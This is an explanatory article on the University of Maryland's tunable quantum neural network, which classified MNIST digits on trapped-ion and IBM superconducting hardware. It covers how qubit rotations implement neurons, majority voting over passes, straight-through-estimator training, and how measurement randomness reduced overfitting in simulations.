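# The University of Maryland's Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Quantum Computers

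## The experiment and the ideas needed to follow it

A quantum neural network is a machine-learning model in which parts of a quantum computer do some of the work that software does in a conventional network. In July 2026, seven researchers at the University of Maryland published an experiment with a small quantum neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. Its hidden neurons, the units between the input and the output, were qubits, the basic elements of a quantum computer. The team trained the network on an ordinary computer, then ran it on a trapped-ion quantum computer at the university's Joint Quantum Institute (JQI) and on IBM's superconducting quantum processors.

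A setting in the design controls how much randomness measuring the qubits adds to the network. A moderate amount raised the share of correct answers on a small sample of images the team ran on IBM's processors and on one difficult image it ran on both kinds of machine. Too much randomness lowered the share again. With the setting at zero, a perfect machine would get the difficult image wrong every time, but the real machines sometimes got it right. The team attributes this to hardware errors, and found that deliberately adding more errors could help with such an image up to a point.

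The work began with a theoretical paper in March 2025. *Natural Quantization of Neural Networks* (Barney, Lakhdar-Hamina and Galitski, 2025) described the design and tested it in simulation. Victor Galitski is a theoretical physicist, and Richard Barney and Djamil Lakhdar-Hamina were graduate students in his group. According to UMD Physics, the university's physics department, Galitski then took the proposal to experts at IBM and to Norbert Linke and Alaina Green, who build and run trapped-ion computers at JQI. The experimental paper's other authors are Xingxin Liu, then also a graduate student at JQI, and Sarah Miller, a machine-learning specialist at the university's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. None of the authors is from IBM, and the team sent its circuits to the company's processors through a cloud service.

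Lakhdar-Hamina, Liu and colleagues posted *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* as a preprint on 28 July 2025. *Physical Review Letters* published it on 22 July 2026 (volume 137, article 040601) as an Editors' Suggestion, a label for papers that the editors particularly recommend. The team made two claims more cautiously in the journal version. The preprint's abstract ends with the hope of "a route to near-term quantum advantage", meaning a task on which a quantum computer beats any ordinary one. In the journal, the team writes only of a possible route to networks that ordinary computers cannot simulate. The team also explains how hardware errors tip a difficult image from one answer to another. It presented this explanation as the cause in the preprint, but describes it in the journal as "consistent with" the measurements.

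### Layers, weights, training and inference

A neural network is a series of calculations arranged in layers. For digit recognition, the input layer holds one number for each pixel of the image. The output layer holds ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the largest gives the network's answer. The hidden layers lie between the two.

Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects the other. To find the value of a hidden neuron, a computer multiplies every value in the previous layer by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. The result is the neuron's weighted sum. In many networks the neuron's value can then fall anywhere in a continuous range. The Maryland network keeps only the sign of the sum, so that a hidden neuron is always +1 or −1:

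value of neuron *i* = sgn(*W*<sub>i1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>i2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here the *d*'s are the values in the previous layer and the *W*'s are the weights. Suppose three neurons have the values +1, −1 and +1, and their connections to the next neuron have the weights 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.4, so the next neuron's value is −1. A weighted sum of −40 would also give −1, so the neuron's value doesn't show how far the sum was from zero.

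The tunable design uses that lost information. It has a width parameter, *a*. When a neuron's weighted sum is closer to zero than *a*, the neuron takes a random value, with odds that depend on the sum. At *a* = 0 there is no randomness, and the network is an ordinary binary one.

Training is the search for good weights. A program runs labelled images through the network, compares the output with the correct digit, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. During inference, which follows training, the weights stay fixed and the network classifies new images. The Maryland team did all of its training in simulation and used the quantum computers only for inference.

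Researchers often add randomness to a network during training, because a procedure that always takes the same path can get stuck at an answer that is nearly right. UMD Physics gives the example of a program that mistakes a sloppy seven for a one. The Maryland team looked for a similar benefit from randomness during inference, where it is less commonly used. A pass, or shot, is one run of an image through the whole network. Because the randomness can change the answer from one pass to the next, the team ran each image several times and, in its test on a sample of images, took the most common answer as the network's final answer.

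The term "validation rate" means the share of correct answers, and it has two uses. Over a set of test images, a rate of 50% means that the network classified half of them correctly. For a single image, it means that half of the passes gave the right digit.

### The MNIST digits

The images come from MNIST, a standard test dataset in machine learning since the mid-1990s. It contains 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, and has a label that gives the correct digit. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The lecture notes *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) present MNIST as the "Hello World" of deep learning, after the first program that beginners traditionally write.

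In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits back to their writers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had released a training set written by about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high school students. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed digits from both groups so that the training and test images would resemble each other. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in the larger grid.

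Students wrote the first 5,001 of the 10,000 test digits, and 48 census employees wrote the rest. The employees' digits are so clean that most classifiers make few errors on them. The difficult image in the Maryland experiment has the index 6929. If that index follows the standard order of the test set, a census employee wrote the digit, and it may be hard mainly for a network this small.

Ordinary software already classifies MNIST images almost perfectly, so a quantum network has almost no room to do better. *Establishing Baselines for Photonic Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) reports test errors as low as 0.6% for the best convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and around 1.1% for simpler layered networks. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020), An, Lee and colleagues combined several networks and classified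 99.91% of the test images correctly, making nine mistakes in 10,000. MNIST appealed to the Maryland team because it was convenient. The format is ready-made, the correct answers are known, and physicists can compare a network's behaviour on different machines without first working out whether the task is feasible.

Such comparisons are less certain when the test set is small. Yadav and Bottou calculate that a 1% error rate on all 10,000 images has a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way. The Maryland team ran 55 test images on IBM's processors. For that many images, the same formula gives a margin more than thirteen times as wide at the same error rate.

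### Qubits, gates and noise

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two states that stand for 0 and 1. In the Maryland machine, these are two internal states of an ytterbium ion, a charged atom that electric fields hold in place. In IBM's processors, they are two states of a small superconducting circuit. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a combination of both states, and quantum mechanics then predicts only the probability of each measurement result. A measurement always gives 0 or 1, destroys the superposition, and leaves the qubit in the corresponding state. In the Maryland network, a 0 counts as +1 and a 1 counts as −1.

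A gate is an operation on one or more qubits, which the machine carries out with, for example, a microwave or laser pulse. The network needs only one type, the rotation. One can picture the qubit as an arrow that points straight up for 0 and straight down for 1. A rotation tips the arrow through an angle *θ*, and if the arrow started upright, the probability of measuring 1 is sin²(*θ*/2). No rotation always gives 0, a half turn (180 degrees) always gives 1, and a quarter turn makes the two results equally likely. A rotation of 60 degrees gives 1 in a quarter of all measurements. The experimenters can therefore set any probability by choosing the angle, and the Maryland design derives each angle from a neuron's weighted sum.

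Gates that act on two qubits can entangle them, which means their joint state cannot be captured by describing each qubit separately. For example, two entangled qubits can each give 0 or 1 at random when measured, yet always give the same result as each other. Much of the interest in quantum computing comes from entanglement, but the basic Maryland network does not use it. Its qubits do not interact during a pass, so a single qubit could run the whole circuit, one neuron at a time. The experiment used two-qubit gates only to introduce errors deliberately.

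Real machines also make unintended errors, which physicists call device noise. A pulse can turn a qubit slightly too far, a fluctuation in the surroundings can disturb a stored state, and a detector can register a 0 as a 1. Like the intended measurement randomness, device noise makes answers vary from pass to pass, and one wrong answer is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

Measurement randomness affects only neurons whose weighted sum lies within *a* of zero, but device noise can flip any neuron, however far its weighted sum is from zero. The team could not switch device noise off, but they could add more by inserting a gate followed immediately by its inverse. The two gates cancel out in a perfect machine but introduce additional errors in a real one.

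### How the quantum and ordinary computers shared the work

The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. An ordinary computer first uses the trained weights to calculate 16 weighted sums of the pixel values, then converts each sum into a rotation angle. The quantum machine rotates its qubits by those angles and measures them. The 16 results, each +1 or −1, are the values of the first hidden layer. The ordinary computer uses them to calculate the weighted sums and angles for the second layer, and the cycle repeats until the third layer has its values. For the output layer, the ordinary computer multiplies the last 16 values by a final set of weights to get the predicted digit, without using any qubits.

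The team ran a complete network on quantum hardware in the sense that qubits supplied the value of every hidden neuron, 48 values per pass. The team used ordinary computers for training, the weighted sums and the output layer.

The quantum computer does only a small share of the arithmetic. If the network takes in all 784 pixels and has ten outputs, it has 13,216 weights, and 12,544 of them, about 95%, connect the image to the first hidden layer. The ordinary computer therefore finishes most of the multiplication before the first qubit is rotated. At *a* = 0, the ordinary computer has already determined the sign of each weighted sum, and the qubit only has to end up in the matching state. Anything the qubits add at that setting is error, so the *a* = 0 network is useful for probing device noise.

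### What the team wanted to learn

According to UMD Physics, the team wanted to find out when quantum features help a neural network and when they harm it, and was not trying to outperform existing networks. Barney and colleagues also wrote that state-of-the-art quantum networks were not their main concern.

The researchers were more interested in the difficulty of comparing quantum networks with ordinary ones. The two usually differ in several ways at once, such as their size, the function that turns weighted sums into neuron values, and the training method. If the quantum network scores better, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. The tunable design keeps the same layers and connections, so the researchers can change *a* to move from ordinary to quantum operation and see how this affects the answers.

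Barney and colleagues reported a "quantum advantage" (their quotation marks) in their simulations, meaning that the network made fewer mistakes at some values of *a* above zero than at *a* = 0. Most physicists use the term to mean that quantum hardware can do something that ordinary hardware cannot. The result is not evidence of that, because the simulations ran on an ordinary computer.

The American Physical Society's Physics Magazine (2026) announced the paper as work that would help establish whether trainable models can exploit "superposition and other quantum effects". That description is fair for superposition, since *a* directly controls how far the qubits go into it, but not for entanglement. The team plans to study the possible benefits of entanglement with a new network.

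## How a qubit acts as a neuron

The value of an ordinary binary neuron is the sign of its weighted sum. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) counts a sum of zero as positive by convention. It also restricts the weights to +1 and −1 to make networks faster and reduce their power use. A processor can then replace most of the arithmetic with simple operations on bits. On a graphics processor, the paper's MNIST network ran seven times faster with code written for these operations than with unoptimized code, and was just as accurate.

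Their most accurate binary network, with three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, misclassified 0.96% of the MNIST test images, so two-valued neurons can classify digits well if there are enough of them. The Maryland network has only 16 neurons per layer, but its weights can take any value.

Courbariaux and colleagues also described a random binary neuron. The chance that it outputs +1 rises linearly from 0% when the weighted sum is −1 to 100% when it is +1. They found this version more appealing than the sign rule, but it requires hardware that generates random bits, so they mostly used the sign rule. In the Maryland design, measuring a qubit supplies the random bit.

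### From weighted sum to measurement

Each hidden neuron gets its value in six steps:

1. The ordinary computer calculates the neuron's weighted sum, *x*.
2. The computer divides *x* by the width parameter *a*. If the answer is above +1 or below −1, the computer replaces it with +1 or −1. The result is φ<sub>a</sub>(*x*).
3. The computer converts φ<sub>a</sub>(*x*) into a rotation angle, *θ*.
4. The quantum machine rotates the neuron's qubit by *θ*.
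5. The machine measures the qubit. A 0 makes the neuron's value +1, and a 1 makes it −1.
6. The ordinary computer uses that value, with the 15 others from the same layer, to work out the weighted sums of the next layer.

The second step in symbols is:

φ<sub>a</sub>(*x*) = *x*/*a* when *x* lies between −*a* and +*a*, and sgn(*x*) otherwise

Barney and colleagues call φ<sub>a</sub> the network's activation function, the usual name for the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its value. Here, φ<sub>a</sub> only turns the sum into a number from −1 to +1, and the measurement then turns that number into one of the two permitted values.

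Every qubit starts in the state 0, with its arrow pointing straight up. For the first hidden layer, the angle is:

*θ* = (π/2)(1 − φ<sub>a</sub>)

In degrees, the angle is 90 × (1 − φ<sub>a</sub>). When φ<sub>a</sub> is +1, the arrow stays upright and the measurement gives +1. When φ<sub>a</sub> is −1, the arrow makes a half turn and the measurement gives −1. A weighted sum of zero gives a quarter turn, which makes +1 and −1 equally likely.

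### Why later layers need a different angle

The same 16 qubits serve all three hidden layers, and a measured qubit stays in the state the measurement found. A qubit that has just given −1 therefore enters the next layer with its arrow pointing down. If its next weighted sum is large and positive, φ<sub>a</sub> is +1 and the first-layer formula gives an angle of zero. This would leave the arrow pointing down and produce −1 instead of the intended +1.

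The formula for the second and third layers corrects for this:

*θ* = (π/2)(*d* − φ<sub>a</sub>)

Here *d* is the qubit's own result from the previous layer. In the example *d* is −1 and φ<sub>a</sub> is +1, so the angle is −180 degrees, a half turn in the opposite direction that brings the arrow upright. If *d* is +1, the formula is the same as for the first layer.

The formula brings the arrow to the same final direction, 90 × (1 − φ<sub>a</sub>) degrees from vertical, whether it starts at the top or the bottom. Because the formula includes *d*, the team didn't need to reset every qubit to 0 after each measurement. With resets, they could have used the first-layer formula throughout.

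A qubit's previous result is used twice in the calculation for its next neuron. It is one of the 16 values in the weighted sum, where its weight determines how much it contributes. It is also *d* in the angle formula, where it only indicates which way the arrow points at the start.

The Maryland group used the same φ<sub>a</sub> in a later design with entangled qubits. *Measurement-Induced Quantum Neural Network* (Argyle, Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues, 2026) replaces *d* with 1 in the formula for every layer. The machine may leave some qubits unmeasured in a given layer, and those qubits have no new result to use as *d*.

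### The chance of measuring +1

The two papers on the basic design specify the angles. The derivation here works out the odds from those formulas, using the standard definition of the rotation. The circuit rotates each qubit about the *y* axis, an operation that PennyLane's *qp.RY*, a page from the manual of a quantum programming library, defines with this matrix:

| | Start in 0 | Start in 1 |
|---|---|---|
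| End in 0 | cos(*θ*/2) | −sin(*θ*/2) |
| End in 1 | sin(*θ*/2) | cos(*θ*/2) |

IBM Quantum's *RYGate*, a page on the same operation in the company's own software, has the same matrix. Squaring an entry gives the probability of that result. Since a measured 0 counts as +1, the chance of +1 comes from the top row:

- starting in 0 (*d* = +1): cos²(*θ*/2) = (1 + cos *θ*)/2
- starting in 1 (*d* = −1): sin²(*θ*/2) = (1 − cos *θ*)/2

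The next step is to insert the angles. For *d* = +1, *θ* is π/2 − πφ<sub>a</sub>/2, and the cosine of that angle is sin(πφ<sub>a</sub>/2). For *d* = −1, *θ* is −π/2 − πφ<sub>a</sub>/2, and its cosine is −sin(πφ<sub>a</sub>/2). The minus sign cancels the one already in the second expression, so both cases give the same answer:

chance of +1 = (1 + sin(πφ<sub>a</sub>/2))/2

This holds in every layer. The odds no longer depend on the previous result *d*, only on the weighted sum and the width parameter.

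At *a* = 1, this neuron is close to the random neuron of Courbariaux and colleagues. In both, the chance of outputting +1 is zero at a weighted sum of −1, 50% at zero and 100% at +1. Between those points, the Maryland curve is part of a sine wave, while the Courbariaux curve is a straight line. The sine curve is steeper near the middle and flatter near the ends, but the two never differ by more than about 11 percentage points. The sine shape comes from the angle formula, and the same qubits could produce a straight line if the computer calculated the angles differently.

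The formula also gives the neuron's average value over many passes, which is sin(πφ<sub>a</sub>/2). This average changes smoothly with the weighted sum, like a neuron's value in many conventional networks, but in any single pass the next layer receives only +1 or −1.

### One neuron at several widths

In a network with *a* = 0.5, a neuron with a weighted sum of 0.2 has φ<sub>a</sub> = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the qubit starts in 0, the angle is 90 × (1 − 0.4) = 54 degrees. The sine of 36 degrees (0.4 × 90) is 0.588, so the chance of +1 is (1 + 0.588)/2, or about 79%. In the other 21% of passes, the neuron's value is −1 even though its weighted sum is positive.

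If the qubit's previous result was −1, the angle is 90 × (−1 − 0.4) = −126 degrees. The arrow starts at 180 degrees and turns back by 126. This leaves it 54 degrees from vertical, as in the first case, so the chance of +1 is again 79%.

The table shows how changing *a* affects a neuron whose weighted sum stays at 0.2. The percentages are calculated for a perfect machine.

| *a* | φ<sub>a</sub> | Angle if the qubit starts in 0 | Angle if it starts in 1 | Chance of +1 |
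|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | −180° | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 18° | −162° | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 54° | −126° | 79.4% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 72° | −108° | 65.5% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 88.2° | −91.8° | 51.6% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 89.8° | −90.2° | 50.2% |

At *a* = 0, φ<sub>a</sub> is the sign of the weighted sum. The computer can't divide by zero, so it applies the sign rule directly. Each rotation then either leaves the qubit alone or flips it, without any superposition, so a perfect machine always gives the same result.

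At the other extreme, when *a* is very large, every rotation leaves the arrow almost horizontal and every neuron is close to a fair coin toss. The last hidden layer then carries almost no information about the image. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues write that the classification becomes uniformly random in this limit and the validation rate approaches 10%. Over a test set with equal numbers of each digit, the rate must be 10%, because the answers are unrelated to the images. For a single image, the chance of a correct answer could be somewhat higher or lower, because the output layer still multiplies the 16 random values by fixed weights, which may make some digits more likely than others.

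Between the extremes, *a* determines which neurons become random and how random they are. At *a* = 0.5, a neuron with a weighted sum of 0.6 always follows the sign rule, one with a sum of 0.4 breaks it in about 2% of passes, and one with a sum of 0.02 breaks it almost half the time. The randomness therefore mainly affects neurons whose values a slightly different image could have flipped. Barney and colleagues also simulated a design in which every neuron has the same chance of taking the wrong value, however large its weighted sum.

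The effect of *a* depends on the weights. If a programmer doubled *a* and every weight leading into the hidden layers, each φ<sub>a</sub> would stay the same, and so would all the odds. Two networks with the same *a* can therefore have different amounts of randomness. Argyle and colleagues used *a* = 3 for their own MNIST network, which had different weights and 64 qubits, so comparing that value with the Maryland network's *a* = 0.5 doesn't show how much more or less random their network was.

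The same *a* can also make many neurons random in one layer of a network and few in another, because the weighted sums in each layer may be spread over quite different ranges. A sum in the first hidden layer combines the pixels of a whole image, while a sum in the second or third combines only 16 values, each +1 or −1.

### Why answers vary from pass to pass

If five neurons in one layer each have a 79.4% chance of following the sign rule, the chance that all five follow it in the same pass is 0.794⁵, or about 32%. In roughly two-thirds of passes, at least one neuron takes the opposite value, and the next layer receives different inputs.

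Such a change may or may not matter further on. The earlier example of a weighted sum had three neurons with the values +1, −1 and +1 and the weights 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1, which gave −0.4. At *a* = 0.5, the next neuron's chance of being +1 is then about 2%. Reversing one input changes the sum by twice that input's weight:

- If the first input becomes −1, the sum falls to −1.4 and the next neuron is certain to be −1.
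- If the second becomes +1, the sum rises to 1.2 and the next neuron is certain to be +1.
- If the third becomes −1, the sum is −0.2 and the chance of +1 rises to about 21%.

Randomness can therefore affect a neuron even when its own measurement is certain. A sum of 1.2 or −1.4 fixes the measurement result, but the sum can change between passes because the neuron's inputs do. By the third hidden layer, many small differences may have cancelled out, or a single one may have changed the predicted digit. Most passes should still agree on a clear image, but they may be split between two or more digits on a borderline one.

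### Choosing the most common answer

For each of the 55 test images, the team took the most common answer from ten passes. Barney and colleagues had used 15 passes in their simulations and found little benefit beyond about ten. They also considered avoiding voting by training the network with *a* above zero and then setting *a* to zero for inference, so that one pass would be enough.

The digit that appears in the most passes wins, even if it appears in fewer than half of them. For example, a digit that appears in four passes out of ten wins if no other appears more than three times. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues call this procedure a majority vote.

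Voting makes the network more consistent. If each pass on an image gives one digit with a probability of 60% and a rival digit with a probability of 40%, the first digit wins a 15-pass vote about 79% of the time. (The match with the single neuron's 79% is a coincidence.) With 101 passes, it would win about 98% of the time. With ten passes, about one vote in five would end in a tie. If a coin toss settled the ties, the first digit would win about 73% of the votes.

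These figures are the same whether the first digit is right or wrong. If the digit that appears 60% of the time is wrong, a single pass is correct 40% of the time, but a vote over 15 passes is correct only 21% of the time, and a vote over 101 passes about 2%. Voting makes the most likely answer even more likely, so it corrects occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more common. Randomness therefore helps with a borderline image after a vote only if it makes the right digit the most common answer.

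The difference matters when comparing the experiment's results, because those for the 55 images come from votes and the single-image rates do not. A 60% success rate for one image would give the correct answer in most votes, while a 20% rate could give the wrong answer in nearly all of them.

Voting also discards the margin by which a digit won each pass. In their later design, Argyle and colleagues averaged the output scores over 200 passes and chose the digit with the highest average. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose that in two passes a 7 scores 0.51 and a 1 scores 0.49, and in a third the 7 scores 0.10 and the 1 scores 0.90. The 7 wins the vote by two passes to one, but the 1 has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.37.

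### Why one qubit is enough

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues call the basic circuit "separable". No gate links two qubits, so one qubit can affect another only after it is measured, when the ordinary computer uses the result in the next layer's weighted sums.

Once the values of the previous layer are known, the 16 measurements in a layer are independent, so the chance of any pattern across the layer is the product of 16 separate chances. For example, if one neuron has a 79% chance of being +1 and another has a 50% chance, the chance that both are +1 is about 40%. The machine can measure the qubits all at once or one after another without changing these probabilities.

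To run the network on a single qubit, the machine would rotate and measure the qubit for the first neuron, store the result in the ordinary computer, and then reuse the qubit for the second neuron. After 16 rounds, the computer would have all the first layer's results and could calculate the weighted sums for the second layer. A full pass would take 48 rotations and 48 measurements. The layers would still have to run in order, because each sum depends on all the results from the previous layer.

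Using a single qubit would require one change to the angle formula. With 16 qubits, *d* is the result of the neuron in the same position in the previous layer. If one qubit did all the work, *d* would have to be its most recent result, whichever neuron that belonged to, because that result determines where the arrow starts. Alternatively, the machine could reset the qubit to 0 before each neuron and use the first-layer formula. Each neuron's odds would be the same with either method.

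Because the qubits work independently, using one instead of 16 takes longer but doesn't change the network's behaviour on a perfect machine. In the microwave version of the trapped-ion experiment, the trap held a single ion. Using one qubit also makes the design easy to move between machines, since the hardware only has to rotate a qubit, measure it and accept a new angle. According to the University of Maryland, the group meant the design to work on any type of quantum computer. The qubits' independence also makes the network easy to simulate on an ordinary computer.

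Argyle and colleagues gave up this independence in their later design. Its gates act on neighbouring pairs of qubits and can entangle them, and the machine can leave some qubits unmeasured between layers. The probability of a pattern is therefore generally no longer the product of the separate qubits' probabilities. The design becomes an ordinary binary network again if the gates act on single qubits, the machine measures every qubit in every layer, and *a* shrinks to zero.

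## How the network was trained and what simulations had shown

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's output is. Barney and colleagues used cross-entropy, a standard choice for classification. The program converts the ten outputs into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct digit's probability. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%.

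The program lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. To find the gradients, it works backwards from the output and multiplies the slopes of all the steps between the weight and the loss, so the product is zero if any one slope is zero.

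This is a problem for a neuron that keeps only the sign of its weighted sum. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero and jumps at zero, so its slope is either zero or undefined. In the earlier example, the weights 0.5, 0.8 and −0.1 gave a sum of −0.4 and a neuron value of −1. Raising the first weight to 0.51 changes the sum to −0.39, but the value is still −1 and the loss stays the same. Every weight that leads into a hidden neuron therefore has a gradient of zero. In the network the team ran on quantum hardware, training would change only the 160 output weights out of 13,216 weights in total.

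*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) notes that this difficulty had already led researchers to replace hard-threshold neurons with smooth ones.

### The straight-through estimator

The Maryland team kept the two-valued neurons and changed how the program calculates the gradients. In the forward direction, a neuron's value is still +1 or −1. In the backward direction, the program treats the neuron as if it had followed a clipped straight line:

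φ<sub>back</sub>(*x*) = *x* when *x* lies between −1 and +1, and sgn(*x*) otherwise

The slope of this line is 1 when the weighted sum is between −1 and +1, and 0 elsewhere. Programmers call the method a clipped straight-through estimator because the gradient passes straight through the neuron unless the sum is outside this range.

Suppose the later layers show that the loss would fall if the example neuron's value rose, with a gradient of −2. The sum of −0.4 is within the range, so the slope is 1 and the gradient for the sum is also −2. Each weight's gradient is −2 times its input. With a learning rate of 0.01, which Barney and colleagues used, the program subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from each weight:

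| Input | Old weight | Gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.52 |
| −1 | 0.8 | +2 | 0.78 |
| +1 | −0.1 | −2 | −0.08 |

The new sum is 0.52 − 0.78 − 0.08 = −0.34. The neuron's value is still −1, but the sum is closer to zero. If the gradient stayed the same, the seventh update would make the sum positive and flip the neuron to +1. The team also used momentum, which adds 90% of the previous step to each new one. With momentum, the neuron would flip on the fourth update.

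If the sum had been −1.4, the slope would have been zero and none of the three weights would have changed.

### Where the method came from and how well it works

Bengio and colleagues named the straight-through estimator but credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version had no clipping. They pointed out that the method is biased, meaning its gradients are wrong even on average. With one layer of neurons, the estimated gradient still has the right sign, so each step goes in the right direction, but this is not guaranteed for networks with more hidden layers, such as the Maryland network.

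They tested it on MNIST in a network where 2,000 units switched other parts on and off. The straight-through version misclassified 1.39% of the test images, the lowest rate of the seven versions they compared. The best version without random units misclassified 1.60%. They called the straight-through version's good performance a surprise.

*MuProp* (2015) reports that the method works well in practice despite its bias, but that an unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) found the biased method effective in every application it tested.

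The method is better justified when *a* is above zero, because a neuron's odds then change smoothly with its weighted sum, and the average loss has a real gradient that the program can try to approximate. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that replacing a hard threshold with a smooth curve in the backward step can be understood as approximating the gradient of a noisy network. The noisy neuron that matches the clipped line is the random neuron of Courbariaux and colleagues, which the Maryland neuron closely resembles at *a* = 1.

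The match is worse at smaller widths. At *a* = 0.316, a neuron with a sum of 0.6 is certain to be +1, and adjusting its weights slightly wouldn't change that. The backward formula doesn't include *a*, so the program still adjusts those weights.

Argyle and colleagues trained their later, entangled design with REINFORCE, an unbiased method that runs a random network many times and favours weights that make low-loss results more likely. Its estimates vary a lot between samples, so they averaged 200 samples for each gradient and subtracted a baseline to reduce the variation. REINFORCE depends on random results, so it would not work at *a* = 0, where the network is not random. The straight-through estimator can train both ordinary and random networks, which makes them easier to compare.

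### The 2025 simulations

Barney and colleagues simulated a much larger network than the one the team later ran on quantum hardware. The simulated network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and ten outputs. It had about 931,000 weights, 70 times as many as the hardware network. They trained it on 5,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and tested it on all 10,000 test images.

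The program updated the weights after each batch of 64 images. It went through the training set 500 times, making about 39,000 updates. The researchers trained networks at several values of *a*, from zero to well above 1, and tested each one with a vote over 15 passes.

At *a* = 0, the network overfitted. Its error on the training images soon fell to zero, while its error on the test images levelled off well above zero. A network with far more weights than training images can fit details that happen to identify those particular images but don't help with new ones, and this network had about 186 weights per training image.

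Some randomness reduced the problem. The best network had *a* = 0.316 and misclassified 4.72% of the test images. At larger widths the error rose again, until it was higher than at *a* = 0.

Barney and colleagues plotted the error at *a* = 0 but did not state its value, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Spin Glass Theory and Its Applications to Learning*, Barney's 2025 doctoral dissertation, includes the same graph, with an error axis marked from 5% to 9%. The improvement was therefore probably no more than four or five percentage points. The researchers also chose the best *a* by its error on the test images, which tends to make the result look slightly better than it would on new images.

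Even the best result is unimpressive for MNIST, partly because of the small training set. The binary network of Courbariaux and colleagues made about a fifth as many errors, but its layers were eight times as wide. The small training set made overfitting easy to see, so it was a good test of whether randomness could help. The results don't show that the same amount of randomness would help a network trained on all 60,000 images.

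### Why randomness can reduce overfitting

Regularization is any method that discourages overfitting. A common one is adding noise during training. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues cite a 1995 paper in which Christopher Bishop showed that adding a little noise to the training inputs has much the same effect as penalizing a network whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly.

Dropout, a more recent method, applies noise to the neurons instead. During training, the program sets randomly chosen neuron values to zero, so later layers can't depend too heavily on any one neuron. Bengio and colleagues estimated that dropout makes training perhaps twice as slow, which they considered a minor drawback.

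The Maryland neurons have a similar effect, but they flip to the opposite value instead of dropping to zero. Each training image goes through the network 500 times, and when *a* is above zero, the hidden values can differ each time. If the weights give the right digit for only one exact pattern of hidden values, they will often fail on the next pass, and the program will adjust them. Weights that work for many similar patterns are more likely to last and to work for a new image that resembles the old one.

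The odds depend on the weighted sum, unlike in standard dropout, so training can make a useful neuron less random by pushing its sum further from zero.

Argyle and colleagues made a more direct comparison with dropout in their later design, where the computer records the value of any unmeasured qubit as zero. They also trained the network on 5,000 MNIST images to test how well the design resists overfitting. Accuracy did not fall substantially until the chance of measuring each qubit dropped to about 10%.

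### The comparison with quantum tunnelling

Barney and colleagues explain the improvement by analogy with quantum tunnelling. They describe a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent moves downhill and can get stuck in a valley that suits the training images but not new ones. They argue that quantum randomness makes it easier for the network to "tunnel out" and reach a better valley.

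In physics, a tunnelling particle passes through a barrier that it doesn't have enough energy to climb, because its quantum wave extends to the other side. Barney's dissertation is mainly about spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic systems with many energy valleys. Quantum effects can allow actual tunnelling between these valleys, so the comparison is natural for researchers in that field.

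For the neural network, tunnelling is only an analogy. The weights are numbers stored in an ordinary computer and are never in a superposition. The measurements produce random values of +1 and −1, which change the gradients and so push the weights in slightly different directions, much as shaking can move a ball out of a shallow dip. Any random number generator with the same odds would have the same effect, and the study itself simulated the measurements on an ordinary computer.

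The network at *a* = 0 also had some randomness in training, because the researchers used stochastic gradient descent, which bases each update on a small batch of images. The measurements added to the randomness from the batches.

It is also unclear whether the network escaped from a valley. At *a* = 0, it already made no errors on the training images, so it was not stuck with a poor fit to them. Randomness changes the landscape as well as the path through it, because the program now reduces the average loss over many possible measurement results. A valley that suits only one pattern of hidden values may no longer be low. The researchers compared error rates, not the paths the weights took, so their results fit either explanation. Barney's summary in the dissertation simply credits regularization during training.

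### Weak measurement with a helper qubit

The same study tested a second source of randomness. In this design, *a* is zero and each neuron's qubit has a helper qubit that starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A two-qubit gate entangles the pair, then the machine measures only the helper and uses the result as the neuron's value.

A setting called *g* controls how strongly the gate links the two qubits. After the gate, the pair is in a superposition of states in which the qubits agree and states in which they disagree. The part in which they disagree has an amplitude of √((1 − sin *g*)/2), and squaring it gives the probability:

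chance that the neuron's value is wrong = (1 − sin *g*)/2

"Wrong" here means different from the value the ordinary network would give. At *g* = π/2 (90 degrees), the chance of a wrong value is zero and the design becomes the ordinary network. At *g* = 0, the qubits are not entangled and both results are equally likely. Physicists call measurements at the settings in between "weak" because the helper gives only partial information about the neuron's qubit and disturbs it less.

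Every neuron has the same chance of producing a wrong value. The best result was at *g* = 5π/19, where the formula gives a chance of about 13%, or roughly 68 wrong values in a layer of 512. When *g* fell below about π/8, where about 31% of values are wrong, the network quickly lost its ability to learn.

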